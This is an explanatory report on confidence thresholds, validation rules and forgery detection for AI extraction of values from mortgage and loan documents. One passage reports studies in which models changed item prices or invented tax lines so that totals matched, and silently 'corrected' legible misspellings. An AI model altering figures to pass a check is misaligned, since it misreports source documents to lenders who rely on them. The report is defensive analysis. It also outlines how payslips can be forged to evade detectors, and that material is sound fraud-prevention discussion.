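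The rule doesn't depend on how many values the staff can handle. A cutoff of 0.994 would send the invented lender's reviewers about 91,000 values a month instead of 40,000. Lonkar treats review capacity as a separate limit. He says a system doesn't qualify for automatic approval if no threshold meets both the error limit and the capacity limit, and he rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

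### Different cutoffs for different fields

The loss from an error varies far more between fields than the cost of a review does. The example below uses invented losses, with c set at $0.20 and k at 0.7, and reviewers make no wrong changes.

| Field | Loss from an error | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's fax number | $0.50 | 0.43 |
| Employer's postcode | $5 | 0.943 |
| Gross monthly income | $50 | 0.994 |
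| Account number for paying out the loan | $500 | 0.9994 |

Lonkar proposes five classes of field, from cosmetic to legally critical, and assigns each field to a class by how it is used instead of by its name. A date in a search index may matter little, while the same date is critical if it determines a filing deadline. He also wants a separate error limit for each kind of critical error, such as wrong amounts, signs or periods, because a weighted average can look excellent even if the system often gets amounts wrong, as long as thousands of unimportant fields are right.

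A round-number default such as 0.7 is not based on any of this. If the scores are well calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 means approving values with up to a 30% chance of being wrong. At the costs above, that makes sense only for fields where an error costs less than about $0.95. Even a threshold of 0.95 makes sense only where an error costs less than $6.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the type of score. If the score measures agreement across five samples, a threshold of 0.7 requires four matching answers, but if a model's confidence scores are nearly always high, the same threshold approves almost everything. Kumar found that his scores were well calibrated for numeric fields but overconfident for free text, so a single threshold for all fields would be too lenient for names and addresses.

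LandingAI advises customers to choose thresholds using a representative sample of their own documents before they go live. Developers do not always have results from such a sample when they first attach scores to values. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe their prototype, which uses scores from 0 to 1 to flag uncertain values in insurance claims. They list comparing those scores with actual accuracy as one of the controls that would strengthen a live system.

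### Setting a threshold with a bounded error rate

A cutoff such as 0.994 requires a very accurate score. Even after recalibration, Kumar's best scores were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points for invoices and 2.5 for receipts, several times the 0.6% chance of error at which review would stop under the cost rule. A lender can instead choose the threshold directly from observed errors, which avoids relying on the score as a probability.

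*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for choosing the threshold. The user first sets α, the highest acceptable error rate among approved values, and δ, the acceptable chance that the method will choose a threshold that breaks this limit. People then mark a random sample of extracted values as right or wrong.

For each candidate threshold, software tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above α. It calculates the probability of finding so few errors in the sample if the rate were exactly α. A small probability is evidence that the threshold is safe. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance, and the simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. *Fixed sequence testing* usually permits more coverage. It tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and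 stops at the first failure.

Take an invented sample of 5,000 values, with α at 0.5% and δ at 10%.

| Threshold | Values approved | Errors | Observed error rate | Probability of so few errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.01 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 3,000 | 8 | 0.27% | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 16 | 0.40% | 0.22 | Fail |

The lender would set the threshold at 0.97. At 0.95 the observed error rate was also below the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce a sample with so few errors about one time in five.

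If the strictest threshold fails, the method returns no threshold and the lender has to review everything. The method is therefore safe to use with a poor score, which leads to low coverage instead of hidden errors. However, it requires a lot of labelled data. The lender in this example would need 460 approved values to pass, even with no errors in the sample. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 error-free values. For the account number in the earlier table, whose cutoff allows an error rate of only 0.06%, the figure is about 5,200. Many lenders will find it easier to have a person check every account number.

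The guarantee depends on several conditions that a bank may not meet. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled examples are drawn independently from the same source as the values the system will later approve. But 5,000 values from mortgage files with 40 fields each come from only 125 files, and some of those files may contain payslips from the same employer. The values are therefore not independent, and the calculated probabilities are too optimistic.

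The labels also have to be right. Jin and colleagues expect banks to have plenty of labels because they hold large volumes of approved historical documents. But if reviewers miss 30% of the errors they see, some wrong values in those records are labelled correct. When the same model repeats such an error, it counts as a success in the test. At a limit of 0.5%, a few of these false successes could decide the result, so it seems worth paying for a fresh, careful reading of the sample.

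The limit applies to the average across all approved values, so a lender could meet it even if 3% of approved incomes were wrong, provided the other fields were nearly perfect. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to several limits at once, so a lender could set one for incomes and another for the remaining fields. The guarantee can also fail by chance. A lender that repeated the whole procedure every month with δ at 10% might exceed the limit in about one month a year.

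### OCBC's test of automatic approval

Jin and colleagues at OCBC built an approval system around this method and published their results in September 2026. They tested it on 500 real invoices from DocILE, 200 synthetic invoices from the FATURA collection and 200 advertising order forms from the VRDU collection. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, read every document.

Only 52% to 64% of the raw extractions were correct, depending on the model and the documents. Names and addresses had to match the answer key exactly, apart from capitals, accents and punctuation. A missing word in an address counted as an error, so some of the errors were probably harmless.

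Their score combines 34 signals in three groups. The *perception* signals indicate whether the value was legible. They include the sharpness and height of the print, the presence of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, agreement with the OCR text, and the model's stated confidence.

The *layout* group tests whether the value was in a plausible place. Software finds the value on the page and measures its position relative to the nearest label. It then retrieves up to 50 earlier pages with text in similar places and checks where the same field appeared on them. This catches errors that legibility checks cannot. Gemini had returned the footer print date as an issue date with near-certain stated confidence, but that value's combined score was only 0.083.

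The *validation* group covers formats, check digits, sums and whether a second model returned the same value. A classifier combines all the signals into one probability. In the full version, when the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score and can still approve it.

The table gives coverage at different limits on the error rate among approved values. In cells with two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second is for Gemini.

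| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Three groups, 10% limit | Full method, 5% limit | Full method, 10% limit | Full method, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% / 0.1% | 39.3% / 42.6% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1% / 7.0% | 66.3% / 70.5% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Order forms | 2.9% / 0.1% | 60.5% / 66.9% | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

At the 10% limit, the models' stated confidence could allow automatic approval of between 0.1% and 7.0% of values, while the full method could allow between 49% and 72%. Agreement across five samples did worse than stated confidence, allowing at most 0.4%. The result held for both models and is strong evidence that information from the page makes automatic approval more practical.

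The limits are very loose for a bank. A 10% error rate across the invented lender's 160,000 approved values would mean 16,000 errors, four times as many as its model makes in total. Tightening the limit to 5% hardly changed coverage of the synthetic invoices but reduced coverage of the real ones from 49% to 28%. Jin and colleagues report no results for limits below 5%, although they describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical financial and compliance error. They give no value for δ, so a reader cannot tell how often the error rate might exceed the limit.

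Coverage was low for different reasons on synthetic documents and real invoices. Qwen read 60.2% of the synthetic fields correctly, so no score could have approved more than about 63% of its values at a 5% error limit. Using the three groups of signals, the system approved 62.4%, almost the maximum, and only better extraction could have raised that figure much. On real invoices the maximum was about 54%, but the system approved 20.7%, mainly because of the score. A lender with a more accurate extractor might get much higher coverage at the same limit, but these results don't show how much higher.

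### From fields to files

A cheque reader extracts one amount from each cheque, so its error rate per value is also its error rate per document. A mortgage file has many fields, and a threshold that looks strict for each one can leave a lot of files with an error somewhere. If 40 fields are each correct 99.5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is

0.995⁴⁰ = 0.82.

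About 18% of files, or 900 of the hypothetical lender's 5,000 a month, would contain at least one error. For 99% of files to be free of errors, each field would have to be correct 99.975% of the time.

Coverage changes even more. If the system has an 80% chance of approving each field, independently of the others, its chance of approving all 40 in a file is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. The invented lender would process fewer than one file a month without a reviewer. For half of all files to skip review, the system would have to approve 98.3% of fields. When a supplier advertises 80% straight-through processing, a person may therefore still have to open nearly every file.

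Reviewers can still save time. LandingAI reports that a large international bank cut manual review time by 40% to 60% on know-your-customer packages of 200 to 300 pages. The figure comes from the vendor, but it fits a process in which staff still open the file and check fewer values in it.

A lender can count only the fields that matter for its decision. If there are five such fields and each is right 99.5% of the time, about 97.5% of files would have all five right. Lonkar goes further and defines the confidence score as the probability that every critical fact in a document is correct. Multiplying the field scores gives a rough estimate of this probability, but it assumes that errors are independent. The lender would have to calibrate the result against whole files, because well-calibrated scores for single fields don't guarantee a well-calibrated score for the file.

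### When documents or models change

A threshold is set using a sample of documents, so it may not suit documents unlike those in the sample. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs from novel ones. A smudged digit that could be a 2 or a 7 is ambiguous and should get a low confidence score. A payslip in a new design is novel, and a model can misread it with high confidence because the print is sharp and nothing looks doubtful.

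Suppose a payroll company changes its payslip, and the new design accounts for 5% of the invented lender's auto-approved values. If 10% of those 8,000 values are wrong, they contain 800 errors, more than the 760 in the other 152,000. The error rate in the auto-approved tier nearly doubles, from 0.5% to 0.98%. Reviewers see none of these errors because the values never enter the queue.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks each input before it reaches the model and rejects those unlike the training data. OCBC's search for similar pages does part of this job. When it finds none, the layout signals fall back on where a field usually appears across all documents, and Jin and colleagues expect the gate to send such values to a person. They add each new document to the index, so the system becomes familiar with a design after a few examples. But if the index includes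 positions that nobody has checked, the system could start to treat a repeated layout error as normal.

LandingAI recommends an alert when the share of low-confidence fields rises above its usual level. A fall should also trigger an alert, because a new model that assigned 95 to every field would empty the review queue. The redesigned payslip might trigger neither alert. Lonkar accepts such signals as a reason to take a sample, but not as evidence of accuracy, which only labelled values can provide. Reviewers' corrections come only from values below the threshold, so the lender also needs to check auto-approved values.

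The lender also needs to run a new test when it changes its own system. Lonkar's list of such changes includes the model, the prompt, the OCR software, image preparation, the conversion of values and the threshold itself. He recommends first running a new version alongside the old one without letting it affect any decision, and keeping the last approved combination ready to restore. The test documents should include templates and time periods that were not used in development.

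New labels can restore calibration fairly quickly. Kumar suggests that about 165 values are enough for a new kind of document, although the cross-validation he describes would normally fit each correction on about 660. Proving a low error rate takes longer. At the limits in the example above, the lender needs at least 460 approved values with no errors. The redesigned payslip would supply these in two working days. A form with five fields that arrives ten times a month would take about nine months, and a person has to read each one until then.

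## Validation rules and reconciliation across documents

A confidence score estimates how likely an extracted value is to be right, while a validation rule checks the value against something else, such as its expected format, the other amounts on the page or a second document. Rules can therefore catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, but only where there is something to check the value against. For example, nothing else in a mortgage file can be used to check the employer's fax number.

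### Formats, ranges and check digits

The simplest rules check a single value. A date of birth must be a real date, and a tax rate must lie between 0 and 1. Such rules catch 31 September or a monthly income of $420,000, but they miss wrong values that look plausible, such as an income of $4,200 extracted as $4,700.

A format rule can also cover a whole document. The program in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), which reads investment account statements, stops with an error if the expected column headings are missing. A redesigned statement then produces an alert instead of values from the wrong columns.

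A *check digit* is an extra digit that the issuer calculates from the rest of a number. Software repeats the calculation on the number it has read and compares the results. Passports have several check digits in the machine-readable zone, the two lines of capitals, digits and "<" symbols at the foot of the photo page. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets the method in *Specifications Common to all MRTDs*. Software multiplies the characters by 7, 3 and 1 in a repeating cycle, adds the products and takes the remainder after dividing by 10. The letters A to Z count as 10 to 35, and "<" counts as 0.

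One of the standard's own examples is the date 27 July 1952, which a passport shows as 520727:

5×7 + 2×3 + 0×1 + 7×7 + 2×3 + 7×1 = 35 + 6 + 0 + 49 + 6 + 7 = 103

The remainder is 3, so the passport shows 5207273. A single misread digit always changes the remainder, because 7, 3 and 1 have no common factor with 10.

The method misses a swap of neighbouring digits that differ by 5. A swap changes the sum by the difference between the digits times the difference between their weights, which is always 2, 4 or 6. For digits that differ by 5, the sum changes by 10, 20 or 30, so the remainder stays the same. The invented passport number AB2734 gives 70 + 33 + 2 + 49 + 9 + 4 = 167. With the 2 and 7 swapped, AB7234 gives 70 + 33 + 7 + 14 + 9 + 4 = 137, so both numbers have the check digit 7.

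For dates, a range rule often catches errors that the check digit misses. Swapping the first 7 and the 2 after it in 520727 gives 520277, which also has the check digit 3, but 77 is not a valid day. A passport number has no such second test. The check digit also misses a G misread as 6, because G counts as 16 and the error changes the sum by a multiple of 10. A final check digit covers most of the lower line again, but it uses the same weights and misses the same errors. No check digit covers the name, nationality or sex.

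International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger test. The standard, from the international standards body ISO (1997), lists less manual intervention among its aims. As the software library Apache Commons describes it, the test moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 to 35, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The web guide *IBAN check digits* uses the example GB29NWBK60161331926819, which becomes 2332112060161331926819161129. That number is too long for most calculators, but it can be divided in pieces by putting each remainder in front of the next digits.

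| Number to divide | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|
| 233211206 | 23 |
| 23 followed by 0161331 | 22 |
| 22 followed by 9268191 | 58 |
| 58 followed by 61129 | 1 |

The IBAN check-digit test catches every error in a single digit and every swap of neighbouring digits. A swap changes the number being tested by 9 times the difference between the digits, times a power of ten, and that amount is never divisible by 97. An entirely wrong number passes about once in 97 attempts, compared with once in ten for a passport field. The Apache code tests only the check digits, so a lender needs a separate rule for length and format. Neither rule checks whose account it is, so an IBAN still passes if the model copies the employer's from the payslip instead of the applicant's.

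### One loan file

The amounts in a bank statement or payslip depend on one another. In Lonkar's equation for a bank statement, each balance equals the previous balance plus credits, minus debits, plus any adjustment.

Suppose the mortgage applicant's bank statement includes the lines below, and the model misreads the rent of $1,200 as $1,700. The last column shows the balance printed on the line above, plus or minus the current line's amount.

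| Line | Credit | Debit | Printed balance | Calculated balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | | 2,310.40 | |
| Salary | 3,150.00 | | 5,460.40 | 5,460.40 |
| Rent | | 1,700.00 | 4,260.40 | 3,760.40 |
| Electricity | | 86.25 | 4,174.15 | 4,174.15 |

Only the rent line fails, by $500. If the model had instead misread the balance after the rent as $4,760.40, the rent and electricity lines would both fail, by $500 in opposite directions. The test also detects lines that the model missed, which have no confidence score. If it missed the electricity line, for example, the balances would differ by $86.25. The test would not detect a wrong date or payee.

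The applicant's September payslip shows gross pay of $4,200, deductions of $1,050, net pay of $3,150 and gross pay for the year to date of $37,800. Nine months at $4,200 make $37,800, so the figures agree. If the model takes all three monthly amounts from the year-to-date column, gross pay minus deductions still equals net pay, but nine times $37,800 is far from the year-to-date total. The lender can't treat every mismatch as an extraction error, because somebody who started in March has had only seven payments by September, and a bonus, a pay rise or unpaid leave can also cause a mismatch.

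Reconciliation also checks the extracted values against other documents. The salary deposit on the bank statement should exactly equal the net pay of $3,150. Last year's tax form shows $48,000, while twelve months at the current salary come to $50,400. The 5% gap comes from a pay rise in January, so this comparison can only be approximate.

It seems safer to use ordinary code than a language model for such comparisons. *FinBalance* (2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked them to record the transactions, build a balance sheet and report contradictions. The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. Comparing a payslip with a deposit is much easier, but a fixed rule does it without error once the values are right.

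There is little published evidence on how many errors validation rules remove. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) compared the minimum payment, due date and balance on customers' statements with a bank's internal records. It found six discrepancies. Auditors confirmed all six, but with so few cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 40%. Checking these six cases also doesn't reveal how many discrepancies the system missed. The benefit of rules also depends on the documents. Jin and colleagues found that rules added little on OCBC's test documents, where wrong values were well formed and had no check digits.

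### How much difference to allow

Every comparison needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still passes. For a running balance, the tolerance should be zero, because the bank calculates balances to the cent. Sums of rounded amounts need a small tolerance. If a company rounds each of n amounts to the nearest cent, their sum can differ from a separately rounded total by up to (n + 1)/2 cents, or about 10 cents for 20 lines.

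A percentage tolerance is simpler but can be too generous. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) allows 0.5% for rounding on invoices. On gross pay of $4,200, that would be $21, so a misreading of $4,209 would pass. The paper's system also skips a test when one of the values is missing and can still count the document as valid, so a payslip could pass because the model failed to extract the deductions. A lender should treat a skipped test on an important field as a reason for review.

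Dates and names need tolerances too. To cope with mixed date formats, Jin and colleagues count two dates as equal if they share at least two components, in any order. Under that rule, 30 September 2026 matches 30 June 2026 because the day and year are the same. That may be acceptable for matching an invoice date to an answer key, but it can also match payslips from different months. An exact match is too strict for names. ICAO lets a country write Ü in a passport's machine-readable zone as U, UE or UXX, so a Ms Müller may appear as MUELLER there and as Müller on her payslip.

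Tolerances are hardest to set for facts that change, such as income from one year to the next. The invented figures below show what might happen if a lender compared annual income from the payslip with last year's tax form in 5,000 files, 100 of which contained a wrong payslip income.

| Tolerance | Wrong incomes flagged | Wrong incomes missed | Correct incomes flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
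|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 2 | 3,900 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 1,200 | 7% |
| 10% | 75 | 25 | 300 | 20% |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | 40 | 56% |

Under the same cost rule and costs used for thresholds, including $0.20 per review, extra flags are worth reviewing if more than about 0.6% of them are real. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 5% is therefore worthwhile, since it adds 915 flags, of which 1.6% are real, but tightening it further to 1% is not, since only 0.3% of the 2,708 flags this adds are real. However, resolving a disagreement between two documents takes longer than checking one value. If it takes five minutes and costs $2, at least 5.7% of the extra flags must be real to justify reviewing them, and 10% becomes the best of the four tolerances.

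False alarms also accumulate across rules. If a lender runs 40 rules and each wrongly flags 1% of files, independently of the others, about a third of correct files will have at least one false alarm. BMO's system has several dozen rules. Shu and colleagues particularly stress avoiding false alarms because they cause costly investigations, delays and a loss of trust. They also report that 10% to 25% of document-rule pairs involve complex or exceptional cases. A fixed rule is likely to get many of these wrong.

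### Finding the wrong value

If gross pay minus deductions does not equal net pay, any of the three values could be wrong. Statistics offices have the same problem with survey answers, and most of their correction systems follow a method that Fellegi and Holt published in 1976. The software looks for the smallest set of fields it could change to make the record satisfy every rule, because errors are fairly rare and one wrong value is therefore more likely than two.

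Suppose the model reads the applicant's gross pay as $4,700. Three rules apply:

- Gross pay minus deductions equals net pay. This fails.
- Net pay equals the salary deposit. This passes.
- Nine times gross pay equals the year-to-date total. This fails.

Changing gross pay to $4,200 satisfies all three rules, and no other single change does. The software therefore points to gross pay.

Picking a field that appears in every failed rule isn't always enough, because changing it can break another rule. Without the year-to-date total, only the first rule fails. Changing net pay to $3,650 would satisfy it, but net pay would then no longer match the deposit. Fellegi and Holt solved this by working out what the original rules imply together. The first two imply that gross pay minus deductions equals the deposit. This implied rule also fails and doesn't contain net pay, so net pay cannot be the only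 error, though either gross pay or deductions could be.

Confidence scores can break the tie if the software gives each field a weight and looks for the set with the smallest total weight instead of the fewest fields. If errors are independent and p is the probability that a value is correct, a suitable weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). With probabilities of 0.75 for gross pay and 0.98 for deductions, the weights would be 1.1 and 3.9, so the software would choose gross pay. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, an article in Statistics Canada's journal, warns that the effect of changing such weights is generally hard to predict.

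The method can fail badly when one mistake produces several wrong values. If the model takes gross pay, deductions and net pay from the year-to-date column, the smallest repair is to change the deposit and the year-to-date total, which are the only two correct values of the five. The same article proposes a generalized method that counts correcting operations instead of fields. Moving all three amounts back to the monthly column could count as one operation, so the true explanation would require the fewest operations. However, somebody has to anticipate that kind of mistake and define the operation.

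More rules also make errors easier to locate. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) had no answer key for the Indian state budget documents it processed, so it tested whether amounts added up at several levels and whether headings matched between different parts of the document. Because these tests overlapped, a failure could be traced to particular pages and rows.

Statistics offices often let software replace the suspect value, for example with one from a similar respondent. A lender can't take an applicant's income from another person's file, so it should use the method only to show a reviewer which value to check first. It should also show the reviewer every value in the failed rule.

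### Reviewing the most influential values first

Statistics offices also found that they were spending too much effort on errors that hardly changed the published figures. *Selective editing* sends people only the suspicious values that could make a real difference. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022) describes the usual score:

score = (observed value − predicted value) × sample weight × suspicion

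The sample weight is the number of people or companies each respondent represents, and suspicion measures how likely the value is to be wrong. In that study, a graded measure of suspicion worked better than one with a few fixed levels. This supports using a probability in the formula instead of a pass or fail.

A lender could replace the sample weight with the effect on its decision. Suppose it lends up to 4.5 times annual income. A $500 error in monthly income changes the maximum loan by $27,000, so a 30% chance of error gives a score of 8,100. A $500 error in a savings balance changes the applicant's available deposit by $500, so even a 90% chance of error gives a score of only 450. The reviewer should check the income first, although it is less likely to be wrong.

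Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, apply machine learning to this kind of ranking. Their data resemble a loan file, since the errors include omitted or misreported assets, income and debts. But a statistics office can accept small random errors because they tend to cancel out in a national total, whereas an applicant whose income is understated is not helped when another applicant's is overstated. Selective editing is therefore better for ordering a lender's review queue than for deciding which items can go unchecked.

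### Errors that pass every rule

A value can be correctly formatted and consistent with the other data but still wrong for the purpose. Suppose the applicant mistakenly uploads a payslip from September of last year. It shows gross pay of $4,000 and a year-to-date total of $36,000, which is nine times $4,000. Twelve months at $4,000 make $48,000, which exactly matches last year's tax form, whereas the current payslip differs by 5%. Only the date or the recent deposits would reveal the mistake. A payslip belonging to a relative with the same surname could also pass these arithmetic checks.

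Sometimes every source contains the same error. A payroll department that records the wrong salary may put it on the payslip and the tax form and pay that amount into the employee's bank account, so all three records agree. Passports can also be issued with errors. ICAO lists cases in which the machine-readable zone gave the holder's country of birth instead of citizenship, or a date of birth that differed from the one printed above it. A forger can also deliberately make all the figures in a file agree.

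A model can make a sum check pass by changing the figures. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on receipts, tickets and hotel bills and observed this particularly in Gemini-3-Pro. Models occasionally changed an item's price or added a tax line that was not on the page to make the items match the total. When the total was missing, models sometimes added up the items and returned the result as if it had been printed.

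This is direct evidence that the failure happens, but it doesn't show how often. On 2,000 test images, Wang and colleagues counted 516 invented values from Gemini-3-Pro and 248 from a smaller model they had trained for the task. Those counts include other inventions, such as made-up invoice numbers, and don't separate out altered sums. On a payslip, a model that misread gross pay as $4,700 might return deductions of $1,550 instead of $1,050, and the arithmetic check would then pass with two wrong values.

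In a related experiment, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models copy what is on the page by asking 15 systems to transcribe documents containing deliberate but legible misspellings. Many of the language models sometimes restored the normal spelling. Qwen3-VL-4B did so 4.9% of the time when it had to read a single highlighted word with scrambled letters. The two traditional OCR programs and Gemini-3-Flash never did. The experiment used words, and amounts have no normal spelling to restore, but a printed total could have a similar influence by making one amount look more likely than another.

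Instructions to the model may add to the risk. OCBC's prompt explains that the gross total equals the net total plus tax, and one of the bank's validation rules later tests the same equation. Although the prompt also asks for amounts exactly as printed, a model could use the equation to calculate a figure it can't read, and that figure would then pass the rule without independent evidence that it is correct. Asking the model to fix a failed sum seems riskier still, since the easiest fix is to change a number. It would be safer to ask again for each amount separately, without mentioning the sum.

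The most direct defence is to check that each value appears on the page. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, describes a system that searches the document's text for every extracted value and for the expected label beside it. The invented deductions of $1,550 would probably fail this search. The paper illustrates the system with made-up figures, so it does not show how well the search works in practice.

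In OCBC's tests, software could find about 98% of the extracted values on advertising order forms, but only 85% to 87% on real invoices. If a lender sent every value the software couldn't find to a reviewer, reviewers would check about one invoice value in seven under that rule alone. Some of those values would be correct, because the OCR software also misreads text. The label matters as well as the value, because a search for the number alone would accept $37,800 as September's pay since that figure is on the payslip.

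## Why a confident reading does not show that a document is genuine

Finding an extracted value on the page shows that the model did not invent it, but not who put it there. If an applicant changes the salary on a payslip before uploading it, an accurate model extracts the false salary, a search of the page finds it, and a reviewer who compares the extracted salary with the payslip sees a match.

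### Three questions about one payslip

A lender that relies on a payslip is assuming that the answer to each of the following questions is yes.

| Question | What can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software read the text correctly? | The page | The page shows $4,200 and the model returns $4,700 |
| Is the document authentic? | Evidence about the file, or the issuer | The employer issued a payslip for $2,800 and the applicant changed it to $4,200 |
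| Is the statement true? | Evidence about the applicant's actual pay | A friend's company issues a real payslip for a job that does not exist |

Any combination of answers is possible. For example, an applicant who loses a payslip and recreates it with the right figures has submitted a forged document that contains a true statement.

An extraction score helps only with the first question, whether the value matches the page. In Kumar's study of invoices and in OCBC's tests, a value counted as correct if it matched the answer key for that page. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict agreement with the page, so a forged salary that the model reads correctly counts as a success. Even with perfect calibration, a score of 0.99 means only that 99% of values with that score match their pages, and any share of those pages could be forged.

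The word "confidence" beside an income on an underwriter's screen is easy to misunderstand. A lender could label the score "reading confidence" and show the result of any authenticity check in a separate field, leaving it blank if nobody has checked.

### A forged file that passes every test

Suppose an applicant earns $2,800 a month before deductions and $2,100 after them. He uses a PDF editor to change his September payslip to show gross pay of $4,200, deductions of $1,050, net pay of $3,150 and a year-to-date total of $37,800. He changes each salary credit on his bank statements to $3,150 and recalculates the balances. He also changes the income on last year's tax form to $48,000.

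These figures match those in the genuine file that illustrated the validation rules, so they pass the same sums and comparisons. The text is sharp, so the gross pay gets a confidence score of 0.998 and passes even the strict cutoff of 0.994. If the lender offers up to 4.5 times annual income, the applicant can borrow $226,800 instead of $151,200.

Another applicant does earn $4,200 and sends a photograph of a creased payslip. The crease runs through one digit and the confidence score is 0.91, so a reviewer checks this genuine payslip even though the forged one passed without review.

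Routing by confidence could regularly produce this result. Sharp print and agreement with the OCR text both raise an extraction score, and a forger working on a computer controls both. Suppose 50 of the invented lender's 5,000 monthly files contain a forged payslip. If the income goes to a reviewer in 20% of genuine files but only 5% of forged ones, reviewers see two or three forgeries a month. A random selection of the same number of files would include about ten forgeries.

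Those percentages are invented, and some forgeries would score badly. A clumsy edit can make a digit hard to read, and layout signals like OCBC's may send an unfamiliar design to a human reviewer. But a forger can discard failed attempts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *AIForge-Doc*, using AI image editors to change one number on each of 4,061 receipts and forms. They removed edits in which OCR software found no text, then inspected the rest and kept only the legible ones. Each edit took less than a second and cost about a cent.

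A forged document can also pass human review, because a reviewer whose task is to compare the extracted values with the page will find that they match. Even if the system raises an alert because the amounts do not add up to the stated total, the reviewer may confirm that the model copied every amount correctly and clear the alert. Reviewers need a separate way to report a document that looks suspicious, even when the extraction is correct, to someone who can contact the employer or the bank.

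### Official warnings and fraud figures

In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned banks about fraud using deepfake media, which is realistic but false content made with AI. Since 2023 it had seen more reports from financial institutions that suspected such fraud, often involving altered or invented identity documents. The schemes included opening accounts to move money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The reports record suspicions, so part of the increase may come from banks paying more attention.

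People made false loan documents before these tools existed. Lee (2026), in *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk*, describes US crimes from earlier this decade and notes that such documents have since become much easier to make.

Other evidence is weaker. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 people in which AI was used most often on bank statements. Respondents may hide or exaggerate such behaviour, and the survey does not measure the share of loan applications affected. *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports the view of an executive whose company sells fraud-prevention services.

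A lender can't work out its own forgery rate from this evidence. It is easy to mistake a high extraction score for proof that a document is genuine, but neither these warnings nor the published tests of forgery detection trace a lender's loss to that mistake, and its cost is unknown.

### What the file can reveal

A PDF contains more than the visible page. Its *metadata* can record the program that made it and the dates it was created and modified. Some editing programs add changes to the end of the file and leave the earlier version in place. Software can look for these traces, unexpected fonts, and leftovers such as another person's name in the bookmarks.

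An edit history doesn't prove forgery, because some issuers add to their own files. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) therefore compares each file with genuine ones from the same issuer. One of its two artificial issuers adds a second revision when it signs a document, so a rule that rejected every revised file would reject all of that issuer's genuine documents.

The paper's six test forgeries also show how a forger can remove the evidence. The simplest edit adds a new font and a new revision. A more careful one rewrites the whole file, restores the original metadata and reuses the font already on the page. Printing and scanning a payslip, or taking a screenshot, removes the PDF's history. Honest applicants do this too, so a lender can't treat a missing history as evidence of fraud.

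*Image forensics* looks for traces in the pixels, such as noise that differs between the edited area and the rest of the page. Older detectors do badly on AI edits. Wu and colleagues tested three on 812 forged images and the 812 originals:

| Detector | AUROC on AI-edited documents | AUROC in its developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, for images in general | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| DocTamper, for documents | 0.563 | 0.98 |
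| GPT-4o, asked for a judgement | 0.509 | none reported |

DocTamper was trained on conventional edits, which leave different traces from AI edits. TruFor scored 0.778 on edits by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image but 0.521, about chance, on those by Ideogram, although the Ideogram result comes from only 85 forgeries. A detector that works on one tool's edits may therefore fail on another's.

AI-generated fakes are also harder to detect among documents than among ordinary photographs. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used the same image generators to remake 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects. They set each of six detectors to accept 95% of genuine images. The best detector found 73% of the fakes among ordinary photographs but only 59% among documents. Large blank areas of a page contain few traces of generation, and detectors often examine only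 the centre of an image. Training the detectors on documents closed part of the gap.

Newer detectors may do much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, a recent generator whose images many older detectors miss. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many genuine documents a detector would reject, so a lender would have to measure that on its own files. Image forensics is also unlikely to help with the edited PDF in the example, because the editor replaces text without disturbing any pixels.

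*Template comparison* checks a document's layout, fonts and wording against known documents from the same issuer. It works best on documents made from scratch. A survey of identity fraud, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), explains that a fully generated identity document never existed as a physical card, so examining holograms or paper texture is less useful and consistency with the template matters more. Such forgeries may still be poor. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could imitate the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. Template comparison offers little protection against an edited genuine payslip, which already has the right template. A lender may also have no samples from a small employer to compare against.

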